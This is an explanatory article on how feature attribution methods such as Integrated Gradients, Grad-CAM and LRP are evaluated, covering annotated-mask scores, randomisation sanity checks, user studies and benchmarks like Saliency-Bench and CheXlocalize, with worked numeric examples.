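# Testing feature attribution methods against ground truth: annotated masks, constructed benchmarks and numeric tests

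## What a feature attribution claims, and how a mask can test it

A feature attribution method takes a trained model, one input and one of the model's outputs, and gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to that output. The parts, or features, are pixels in an image, words in a text or columns in a table. The best-known methods date from 2013 to 2017 and come mostly from work on neural networks that classify images. People use them to find out what a network relies on, for instance when they suspect it has learned an accidental pattern in the training data.

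A classifier given a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a dog and a cat computes a score for each of its categories, and the score for "tiger cat" is high. For that score, an attribution method returns 50,176 numbers, one per pixel, and a colour scale turns them into a heatmap that can be laid over the photograph. If the heatmap highlights the cat's stripes but not the dog, it amounts to a claim that the stripes raised the "tiger cat" score and the dog did not, and that claim could be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, also treat heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input matter more than others to the decision.

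### Where the numbers come from

The simplest methods use the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as one pixel changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the gradients. One backward pass through the network computes all of them.

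Gradients fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat beyond x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, and x gets no credit for a change that it alone produced. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input x′ (for photographs, often a black image) to the actual input x:

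$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the attribution to x is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in F. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, giving larger shares to the neurons that contributed more in the forward pass. *What is relevant in a text document?* states the rule that the shares in every layer must add up to the original score.

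Grad-CAM works on a late layer of a convolutional network, where each "feature map" is a coarse grid that records where some visual pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map and uses that average as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. Software stretches the result, often 14 by 14 cells, to the size of the photograph, so the heatmap shows soft blobs rather than the specks seen in a gradient map.

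Perturbation methods change the input and leave the network's internals alone. Occlusion, used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), covers a patch of the image, runs the classifier again and measures how far the score falls. LIME, proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple, readable model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), builds on the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each feature with its average effect when it is added, across every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

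These recipes can give different answers even when each is applied correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output of 1 to the first number, because the second never limits the result. The Shapley calculation attributes one half to each number, because the output rises only after both have changed from the baseline. Both sets of attributions sum to the output, and they concede that a preference for either is "somewhat subjective". On real models the differences are large. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings. They conclude that every attribution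 method makes assumptions, and that a heatmap is meaningful only alongside the choices behind it, such as the baseline.

### Why the correct answer is normally unknown

Reading a network's weights does not directly show which pixels mattered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the same problem in text models, points out that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests whose conclusions may differ from task to task and from model to model.

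*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that learns to detect cancer in X-ray images from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. Since far more of the centre's patients have cancer, the timestamp predicts the diagnosis, and the network may learn to rely on it, whereas a doctor would look at the lesion.

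If the network relies on the timestamp, a heatmap that highlights the lesion will convince the doctor even though it is wrong, and the correct heatmap, which highlights an empty-looking corner, will seem broken. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. If the network relies on the lesion instead, the first heatmap is correct and the second is wrong, and the image alone can't show which feature the network uses. Zhou and colleagues add that attribution methods are meant to discover features like the timestamp that nobody knew about. This rules out a direct check on natural data, because anyone who already knew the correct answer would not need the method.

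Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should have no part in testing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparing explanations with answers that people have marked as correct beforehand, and even testing whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a text classifier whose "explanation" highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Because an explanation is an approximation and will fail on some inputs, they want faithfulness measured by degree rather than as a pass or a fail.

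A low score on any test also leaves open whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also marks pixels on the leaf underneath. The network may use leaves to recognise butterflies, or the method may have credited the wrong pixels. They report that they could not think of an experiment that separates problems with the model from problems with the attribution method and from side effects of altering the image. They therefore argued from axioms instead, while most other researchers kept looking for experiments.

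### Four ways of checking

The easiest check is to look at the heatmap. A researcher compares heatmaps from several methods side by side, or shows them to volunteers, and judges which ones highlight sensible features. This requires no extra data, and a viewer can notice a surprise, such as a highlighted timestamp, that no prepared test would have covered.

With an annotated mask, researchers can score a heatmap instead of relying on an impression of it. People outline the object in each image, or correct an outline proposed by software, and a program measures how much of the heatmap lies inside. Large collections of these outlines exist for ordinary photographs, so researchers can test a method on the kinds of images and classifiers that people use in practice. A catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists this comparison under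 plausibility because the mask records human expectations.

In a constructed benchmark, the researcher arranges the data, the labels or the model so that the answer can only come from one region, and that region becomes the mask. For example, Zhou and colleagues scramble the original labels and then add a visible change to the images of one class, so a classifier with high accuracy must be using the change. The DFKI catalogue counts such tests as tests of faithfulness, which it calls fidelity, provided that the construction leaves only one way to get the answer. Both kinds of mask rest on the assumption, stated in the catalogue, that a model that predicts accurately does so by using what the mask marks.

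Mask-free tests don't require that assumption, and researchers can run them on any image. Deletion and insertion tests remove or add pixels in the order of their attribution scores and record how the network's output changes. Other tests scramble the network's weights and check whether the heatmap changes, as it should if it reflects what the network has learned. However, removing or adding pixels may produce images unlike any in the training data. A fall in the output could then be due to either the loss of pixels the network relied on or the unfamiliarity of the altered image.

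### The mask scores

A mask score needs one non-negative number per pixel, but most methods produce three signed numbers, one for each colour channel. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) found no agreed way to merge them and tried ten in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, which also introduced two of the scores below. For a pixel with +3 in red, −3 in green and 0 in blue, adding the channels gives 0, while taking the largest absolute value gives 3.

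Let the image have N pixels, let R_i be the merged score of pixel i, and let G be the ground-truth mask, with K pixels.

**Pointing game.** Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, count a hit if the pixel with the highest score lies in G and a miss otherwise. Over many images,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

They compute this for each object category and average over the categories. They also widen every mask by 15 pixels, so that methods with very coarse heatmaps can compete.

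**Intersection over union (IoU).** Choose a threshold t and let B be the set of pixels with R_i ≥ t. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap G|}{|B \cup G|}$$

The threshold is a free choice. Selvaraju and colleagues set it at 15% of the heatmap's maximum and draw a box around the largest connected patch. Zhang and colleagues set it at a multiple of the heatmap's mean, which they tune separately for each method.

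**Relevance mass accuracy.** This is the share of the total attribution that lies inside the mask:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} R_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i}$$

Zhou and colleagues use the same ratio with |s_i|, the absolute value of the signed attribution, in place of R_i, and call it Attr%. The two measures differ when a method gives negative scores. If four mask pixels have +5 each and one background pixel has −10, a heatmap that keeps only positive values has a mass accuracy of 1, while Attr% is 20/30, or 0.67. Which number is fairer depends on whether evidence against the class should count as relevant.

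**Relevance rank accuracy.** Take the K pixels with the highest scores, as many as the mask has, and count how many of them lie in the mask:

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_K \cap G|}{K}$$

All four formulas also apply to text, with words in place of pixels. Some text methods select words without scoring them. For these, Zhou and colleagues report precision (the share of the selected words that are in the correct set) and recall (the share of the correct set that the method selected).

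IoU and the pointing game favour different heatmaps. IoU is high only if the heatmap covers the whole object, and Arras and colleagues object that a classifier may well base its decision on part of it. The pointing game checks only whether the heatmap's highest-scoring pixel falls on the object. Zhang and colleagues saw the difference when they compared two versions of their own method on the same type of network. The version that concentrates on the most distinctive part of an object scored 85.1% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC07, a standard photo collection, against 79.3% for the other version. But it did worse when the task was to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, failing on 57.0% of them against 38.7% for the other version.

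### An example with 16 pixels

Here is a heatmap of four by four pixels. The mask is the two-by-two square that holds the fives.

```
10   0   0   0
 0   5   5   0
 0   5   5   0
 0   0   0   0
```

The heatmap's result depends on the metric. Its highest score, 10, is in the background, so it is a miss in the pointing game. The total attribution is 30, of which 20 lies in the mask, so mass accuracy is 0.67. The four highest scores are the 10 and three of the four tied fives, so rank accuracy is 3/4, or 0.75. At a threshold of half the maximum, five pixels pass, four of them in the mask, so IoU is 4/5, or 0.80.

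If the background pixel rises from 10 to 100, rank accuracy stays at 0.75 because the order of the pixels has not changed. Mass accuracy drops to 20/120, or 0.17, and IoU drops to 0 because only the background pixel now reaches half the maximum. Arras and colleagues describe the same contrast in real heatmaps, where a few extreme pixels outside the mask lower mass accuracy but barely change rank accuracy.

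### Why mask size matters

Suppose a method ignores the classifier and gives all 16 pixels the same score. Its mass accuracy is 4/16, or 0.25, because the mask fills a quarter of the image. Its IoU is also 0.25, and its rank accuracy and pointing game score average 0.25 if ties are broken at random. With a mask of 12 pixels, the same uniform heatmap would have a mass accuracy of 0.75, higher than the 0.67 in the example above. Reports of any mask score should therefore include the size of the mask. Zhou and colleagues plot Attr% against the share of the image that the region fills, with a diagonal line for a random heatmap, so readers can see how far a method scores above chance.

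Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so pointing at the centre of a photograph often hits the object. Zhang and colleagues tested a baseline that always points there in the pointing game. It scored 69.5% on VOC07, where objects are often large, and 27.7% on COCO, which has more crowded scenes. When they kept only images in which the object fills less than a quarter of the picture and an object of another category is also present, the baseline's scores fell to 42.6% and 19.4%. A method that scores 75% on the full VOC07 set is therefore 5.5 points better than always pointing at the centre.

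The effect of mask size can also be mistaken for an effect of question difficulty. In the tests by Arras and colleagues, the mean mass accuracy of the plain gradient rose from 0.49 to 0.82 when they kept only objects of at least 1,000 pixels. They took the rise as a sign that larger, unobstructed objects make questions easier for the network. But a larger mask also contains more stray attribution, and the average alone cannot separate the two effects.

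## Judging heatmaps by eye

Judging a heatmap by eye takes a trained network, a few photographs and a few minutes. It is also close to how people such as doctors and engineers use heatmaps in practice, and a heatmap they can't read doesn't help them, however well it scores on a test. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, dropped the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP from a user study after a pilot because the heatmaps were too noisy to be useful to participants.

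The best argument for judging heatmaps by eye is that a viewer can notice something nobody expected, like the timestamp in the X-ray example. Scoring against a mask of the lesion would count the highlighted timestamp as an error, whereas a viewer might go back and check the images. There is also some evidence that highlights help people make their own decisions. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attributions made people more accurate at spotting fake reviews and at judging whether a film review was positive. In another experiment, on house prices, attributions helped little and sometimes did harm.

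*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) surveys 312 papers that introduced a way of explaining a model, drawn from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. The survey covers every type of explanation, not only heatmaps. Of the 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look reasonable, while 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Only 23% of the user studies recruited experts in the field of application, about 5% of all the papers. Reliance on anecdotes alone declined over the period, but the share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20%.

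Readers of such a paper can't tell how many unconvincing heatmaps it leaves out. But an experiment from 2018 showed that even if a paper included every heatmap and all of them were convincing, they would be weak evidence for the method.

### Randomising the network or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights, which store what it learned in training, with random numbers.

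They computed a heatmap for a photograph using Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They then randomised the weights nearest the output, recomputed the heatmap and measured how similar it was to the original. They repeated this in 17 stages, randomising further layers each time and working back towards the input, until no trained weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the rest intact. They ran the same tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on small pictures of clothing.

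In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, this network did no better than guessing. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a heatmap for a medical scan looked the same whether the network was trained on the correct diagnoses or shuffled ones, it could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

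The heatmaps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, produced nearly the same heatmap no matter how many layers were randomised. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation heatmaps changed but still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them.

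In the Integrated Gradients heatmap for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. However, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

### Why an unchanged heatmap can look right

Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its pictures closely resemble those from Guided Backpropagation. Edges form an object's outline, so the picture appears to highlight the object. A viewer who already knows that the label is "junco" will tend to assume that the bird's outline is the reason for the label.

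They also used a network with a single 3-by-3 filter to show why edges appear in the gradient. The network applies the filter at every position in the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine filter positions around it gave a positive result. In an evenly coloured area that pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random.

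Integrated Gradients heatmaps can also resemble the input because the method multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. For example, suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 5 and 5, the baseline is black and, for simplicity, each pixel has one gradient. Gradients of 0.2, −0.4, 0.6 and −0.5 give attributions of 0, 0, 3 and −2.5. If randomising the network changes the gradients to −0.7, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.6, the attributions become 0, 0, −2.5 and 3. The attributions of both bright pixels have switched sign, but a heatmap of absolute values still highlights the same two pixels.

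### Disputes over how to measure the change

An earlier version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that random and trained networks give similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped develop Integrated Gradients, defended the method in a note on that paper. They traced the similarity to the analysis, which ignored the signs of the attributions and included pixels that match the baseline and therefore always get zero, like the two black pixels above. After they corrected for both, the attributions for the random and the trained network were uncorrelated. This counters the claim that Integrated Gradients ignores the weights, but it does not help a viewer who still sees a bird in the picture. Sundararajan and Taly wrote that understanding how viewers interpret the difference would take more work.

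Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the heatmap, whatever the model's weights are. They added that conclusions drawn from images do not transfer directly to text.

The choice of similarity measure can also change whether a method passes. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. They list Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but its SSIM scores on Inception v3 are close to those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which fail.

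Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with SSIM. For each patch, SSIM multiplies two fractions. The first compares the average scores of heatmaps A and B in that patch, and the second compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

Here cov is the covariance of the two patches, var is the variance of each, and c is a small constant. If the heatmaps are independent noise, the expected covariance is zero and this second fraction is close to zero. A low SSIM counts as a large change, so a method that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would get an excellent score. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why the plain gradient does so well.

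They also argue that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place, so a faithful heatmap should not change completely. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, randomising the layers above them cannot make the output depend on it. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. If one group of neurons has activations at least ten times those of another group of the same size, and its total contribution through random weights is positive, their formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. In a ResNet, whose shortcuts carry signals past some layers, randomising one late layer left the class scores largely unchanged.

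Most of these authors had worked on LRP, which does badly in the randomisation tests, so they had a stake in the outcome. But their point about noise follows from the formula and does not depend on LRP. They also accept the tests' principle that changing the network should change the explanation. They want researchers to use the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation had an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

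A pass-or-fail test still needs a threshold and a measure. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts any SSIM below 0.99 as a change, so a very small difference is enough, since identical pictures score 1. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues, but one of its two remaining measures compares absolute values, which discards the signs that Sundararajan and Taly wanted to keep.

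Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the test images could explain why random and trained networks produce similar heatmaps. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so both networks may respond mainly to it, and similar heatmaps would then be weak evidence about the attribution method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the two networks should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. They concluded that the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass, and that the test may be too weak a basis for choosing between them. However, they compared only these two methods, and their evidence consists of example heatmaps that the reader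 has to judge by eye.

The critics have weakened the case against particular methods, especially Integrated Gradients, but they have not shown that judging heatmaps by eye is enough. A network with random weights can still produce a heatmap that clearly shows the object, and a viewer can't tell from the heatmap alone that the weights are random.

### Whether heatmaps help people catch mistakes

A heatmap could still be useful if it helped people decide when to trust a classifier. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 320 lay participants, who each answered 30 test questions. For each question, participants saw a photograph with a ResNet-34 classifier's label and confidence, and had to say whether the label was correct. About half the participants saw ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest saw photographs from Stanford Dogs, a collection of 120 breeds.

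Some participants got only the label and the confidence score. Others also got a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the set of pixels that best supports the label. Another group got a heatmap from software that finds the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class most similar to the photograph, based on the network's internal features, instead of a heatmap.

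| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet, % correct | Stanford Dogs, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, participants shown the nearest training images did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM heatmaps, and performance did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heatmap. On dogs, participants shown Extremal Perturbation heatmaps or nearest images did significantly worse than those shown confidence scores alone. Those shown Grad-CAM did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant.

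These averages come from an unusually hard mix of photographs. A third had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had altered them slightly to make the classifier fail. Someone who rejected every label would score about two thirds, higher than any of the dog groups did. The scores therefore depend partly on how willing people were to reject a label.

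Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered photographs in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepted labels above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People shown confidence scores were right 84.8% of the time, and people shown heatmaps up to 88.8%. The heatmap made without the classifier brought a similar gain, so much of the benefit may come from directing attention to the object rather than from revealing what the classifier used.

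On unaltered dog photographs, the confidence rule scored 81.1%. People shown heatmaps did worse, while people shown the nearest training images did slightly better, at 82.9%. The paper says heatmaps hurt the team, but people who got only the confidence score also did worse than the rule, and most of them probably knew little about dog breeds. The five-point drop with Extremal Perturbation in the table is better evidence of harm. On the adversarial dog photographs, explanations tended to make people accept wrong labels. The heatmaps often covered a large part of the dog's body without picking out any feature that distinguishes breeds.

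A smaller test with 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision showed a difference in the same direction as the ImageNet result. The six who saw nearest images averaged 76.7% and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, though groups this small provide only weak evidence.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether mask scores predict how accurately people judge the classifier's labels. For correctly classified photographs, they compared each heatmap with a box that people had drawn around the object, using the pointing game, IoU and a pass-or-fail version of IoU. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with human accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22. In the other cases, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often judged the label correctly even when the heatmap hardly overlapped the box. A high mask score is therefore poor evidence that a heatmap will help someone check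 a label. The result doesn't show whether mask scores track faithfulness, because a person can recognise a lorikeet without knowing how the classifier recognised it.

Part of the trouble with dogs may be that people had a different question in mind from the one the heatmap was answering. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?", and both from the broader "why dog?". Fur might separate a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat, so a viewer with the wrong question in mind will misread the heatmap. They propose four scores for these questions. They present the approach as aligned with users, but they compute all four scores by masking pixels and recording how the classifier's probabilities change, and their main experiments involve no human participants. Several of them had also developed the method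 that performs best, Iterated Integrated Attributions, in earlier work. Their distinction is still useful, because anyone who shows people a heatmap can tell them which question it is meant to answer.

### From a heatmap to a testable guess

Nauta and colleagues repeat Leavitt and Morcos's call for "clear, specific, testable and falsifiable hypotheses" about explanations. Looking at heatmaps is a good way to find such hypotheses. If the heatmaps for several X-rays highlight the top-left corner, a doctor can guess that the network uses the timestamp there. To test the guess, a researcher can cover the timestamp on images from the cancer centre, paste it onto images from the general hospital and see whether the predicted diagnoses change. A consistent change in the expected direction would be evidence that the network relies on the timestamp, even if the heatmaps came from a method that had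 failed every randomisation test. The experiment is still worth running if the heatmaps leave the corner dark, because the method may have missed what the network used.

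## Masks drawn by people on real images and texts

Annotated masks allow tests on real photographs, scans and texts, and they can record expert knowledge. A radiologist, for instance, can outline a lung nodule that a computer scientist would overlook. Once a mask exists, anyone can score any later method against it. People's ratings of heatmaps can't be reused in this way. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) point out in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* that new heatmaps may need a new round of ratings, and that people who have taken part in one study can't unlearn the experience before the next.

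### What annotators mark

Annotators are usually told to outline an object, mark the evidence for a label or mark a disease. Different instructions can produce very different masks for the same picture. An outline of a cat includes the tail and gives every pixel equal weight, but someone marking the evidence for "cat" may circle only the face.

Mohseni and colleagues recruited annotators on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. For photographs, annotators drew loops around the areas that explain the object. For texts, they selected the words and phrases that explain why a film review is positive or negative, or that best represent a topic. Ten people annotated each item. The collection covers 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC, 100 from ImageNet, 200 film reviews and 200 newsgroup posts about medicine or electronics.

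Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, bring together eight image datasets whose masks come from all three kinds of instruction:

| Dataset | Images | Task | What the mask shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 5,000 | Man or woman | Regions that annotators found relevant |
| Environment | 5,000 | Natural or urban scene | Regions that annotators found relevant |
| Disease | 5,250 | Lung nodule or none | Nodule, marked by up to four radiologists |
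| Cancer | 361 | Pancreatic tumour or none | Tumour, marked by a medical student and corrected by a radiologist |
| Security | 17,654 | Prohibited item or none, in X-ray scans | Box around the item |
| Pet | 7,390 | 37 breeds of cat and dog | Outline of the animal |
| Action | 11,511 | 127 actions | Outline of the foreground |
| Object | 4,318 | 20 kinds of object | Outline of the object |

Some images have no mask. Scans without a nodule have nothing to outline, and annotators marked only 3,454 of the gender photographs and 3,052 of the environment photographs.

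Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat the outlines of pets as "proxies" for the regions a person would give as an explanation. But the outline of a husky is the same whether the classifier must tell it from a cat or from another breed, so it can't capture the distinction Elisha and colleagues drew between "why dog?" and "why husky?"

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) built *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support a label. ERASER scores how well a model's selection matches the marked words, and separately measures how the output changes when the selected words are deleted. Annotators of text also have to decide how much to mark. If three sentences in a review each show that the critic disliked the film, marking one is enough to justify the label, but a method that highlights either of the other two will then get no credit for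 it.

Other researchers use the sentiment of individual words as the reference. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes SST-2, a dataset of sentences in which each word also has a tag from very negative to very positive. Several papers compare attributions with these tags. It also cites a paper that compares methods on the phrase "used to be my favorite" from an online review. The researchers preferred their own method because only that method marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. This matches how people read the phrase, but the classifier may have processed it differently.

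### How disagreement affects the mask

Mohseni and colleagues give a pixel more weight the more annotators selected it, so the mask preserves disagreement between annotators. Suppose an animal covers four pixels, and all ten annotators select the face pixel but only two select each of the three body pixels. The graded mask is then 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, while an ordinary outline is 1, 1, 1 and 1.

They score a heatmap by its mean absolute error, the average difference per pixel between heatmap and mask. The choice of mask can change which heatmap scores better. Within the animal, a heatmap that highlights only the face (1, 0, 0, 0) has an error of 0.15 against the graded mask and 0.75 against the outline. A heatmap that highlights the whole animal has errors of 0.6 and 0, respectively.

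Before using the graded masks for photographs, Mohseni and colleagues cropped them to an exact outline of the object that two of them had drawn. This removes slips of the hand, but also any background that an annotator selected on purpose. If several people selected the rails because they thought these helped to identify a train, the finished mask excludes them.

The lung scan masks in *Saliency-Bench* include a nodule if at least half of the radiologists agreed on it. A nodule that two of four radiologists marked therefore appears in the mask just like one that all four marked, while a nodule that only one marked is left out. For the gender and environment photographs, five annotators marked the regions and several evaluators reviewed them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that individual biases may remain.

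Disagreement between annotators limits how precise any mask score can be. Suppose two radiologists agree on the position of a square nodule, but one draws its border a pixel further out on every side. The IoU of the two outlines is 400/484, or 0.83, if the smaller one is 20 by 20 pixels, but only 36/64, or 0.56, if it is 6 by 6. A heatmap identical to one radiologist's outline of the small nodule would therefore score only 0.56 against the other's. If two methods differ by a few hundredths on such nodules, their ranking could depend on which radiologist drew the mask.

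In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten common conditions. One group of radiologists drew reference masks for a set of chest X-rays, now known as CheXlocalize. A second group marked the same images, and the overlap between their marks and the reference masks served as a human benchmark. All seven methods consistently did worse than the radiologists, according to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, an article for a radiology news site.

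Saporta and colleagues found the largest gap between Grad-CAM and the human benchmark for conditions that are small and have complex shapes. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may explain part of this. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, each cell of a 14-by-14 grid is 16 pixels wide, so a nodule 6 pixels across fills only a small part of one cell.

The human benchmark is fairer than a perfect score, which the radiologists themselves would not reach. But it measures how well people find the disease, so even a perfectly faithful heatmap will score below the radiologists if the network relies on something outside the lesion. Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM matched the masks better when the classifier was more confident, so some of the low scores may be due to the classifier rather than Grad-CAM.

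Other researchers have since reused the CheXlocalize masks, as Saporta and colleagues intended. *MedicalPatchNet* introduces a classifier for chest X-rays that produces its own heatmaps, and uses the masks to compare these heatmaps with those from Grad-CAM and two related methods. The comparison uses mean IoU and the hit rate, another name for the pointing game result. The other three methods explain a different classifier, an EfficientNet-B0, so a difference in scores could come from the classifiers or from how the heatmaps were made.

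### Comparing mask scores with people's ratings

Mohseni and colleagues tested their graded masks on 100 photographs of cats and dogs, using Grad-CAM heatmaps from a VGG-19 classifier. They scored each heatmap against both the graded mask and the plain outline. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.90, but the regression line between them differed significantly from the line for identical scores. The researchers concluded that the graded masks contain additional information. This doesn't follow, because a graded mask has lower values than an outline, so the scores would differ even if the grading were random.

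Their comparison with human ratings is better evidence. Another 200 people each rated a selection of the heatmaps from 1 to 10 for how well each one explained the object. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the scores from graded masks and at 0.27 with the scores from outlines. The graded masks may have done better because annotators tended to select animals' faces and raters also cared about faces. But a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in ratings. The reported p-values are also odd, because the weaker correlation has the smaller p-value even though both come from the same images.

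The ratings have their own biases. No participant rated any heatmap below 3, even though several heatmaps scored below 0.3 against both kinds of mask. These photographs showed several animals, and the heatmap highlighted only one. Participants also rated LIME's blocky heatmaps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the mask scores did not explain the difference.

Raters judged heatmaps more harshly for missing part of the animal than for highlighting the background. This is a problem for anyone who hopes viewers will notice unexpected features, such as the timestamp in the X-ray example.

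### High scores for unhelpful heatmaps

A method can also score well against an annotated mask without isolating the object. An earlier version of *Saliency-Bench* reports results for nine methods on photographs of cats and dogs. RISE, which covers random parts of the image many times and combines the classifier's outputs, had the highest IoU, 0.31. Its recall was 0.999, so its thresholded heatmaps included almost every pixel of the animals. But its precision was only 0.31, so the highlighted area was on average more than three times as large as the animal.

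A reader can't tell whether 0.31 is better than the score for highlighting the whole photograph without knowing how much of each photograph the animal fills. RISE had the lowest score of the nine methods, 0.16, in the pointing game on the same photographs.

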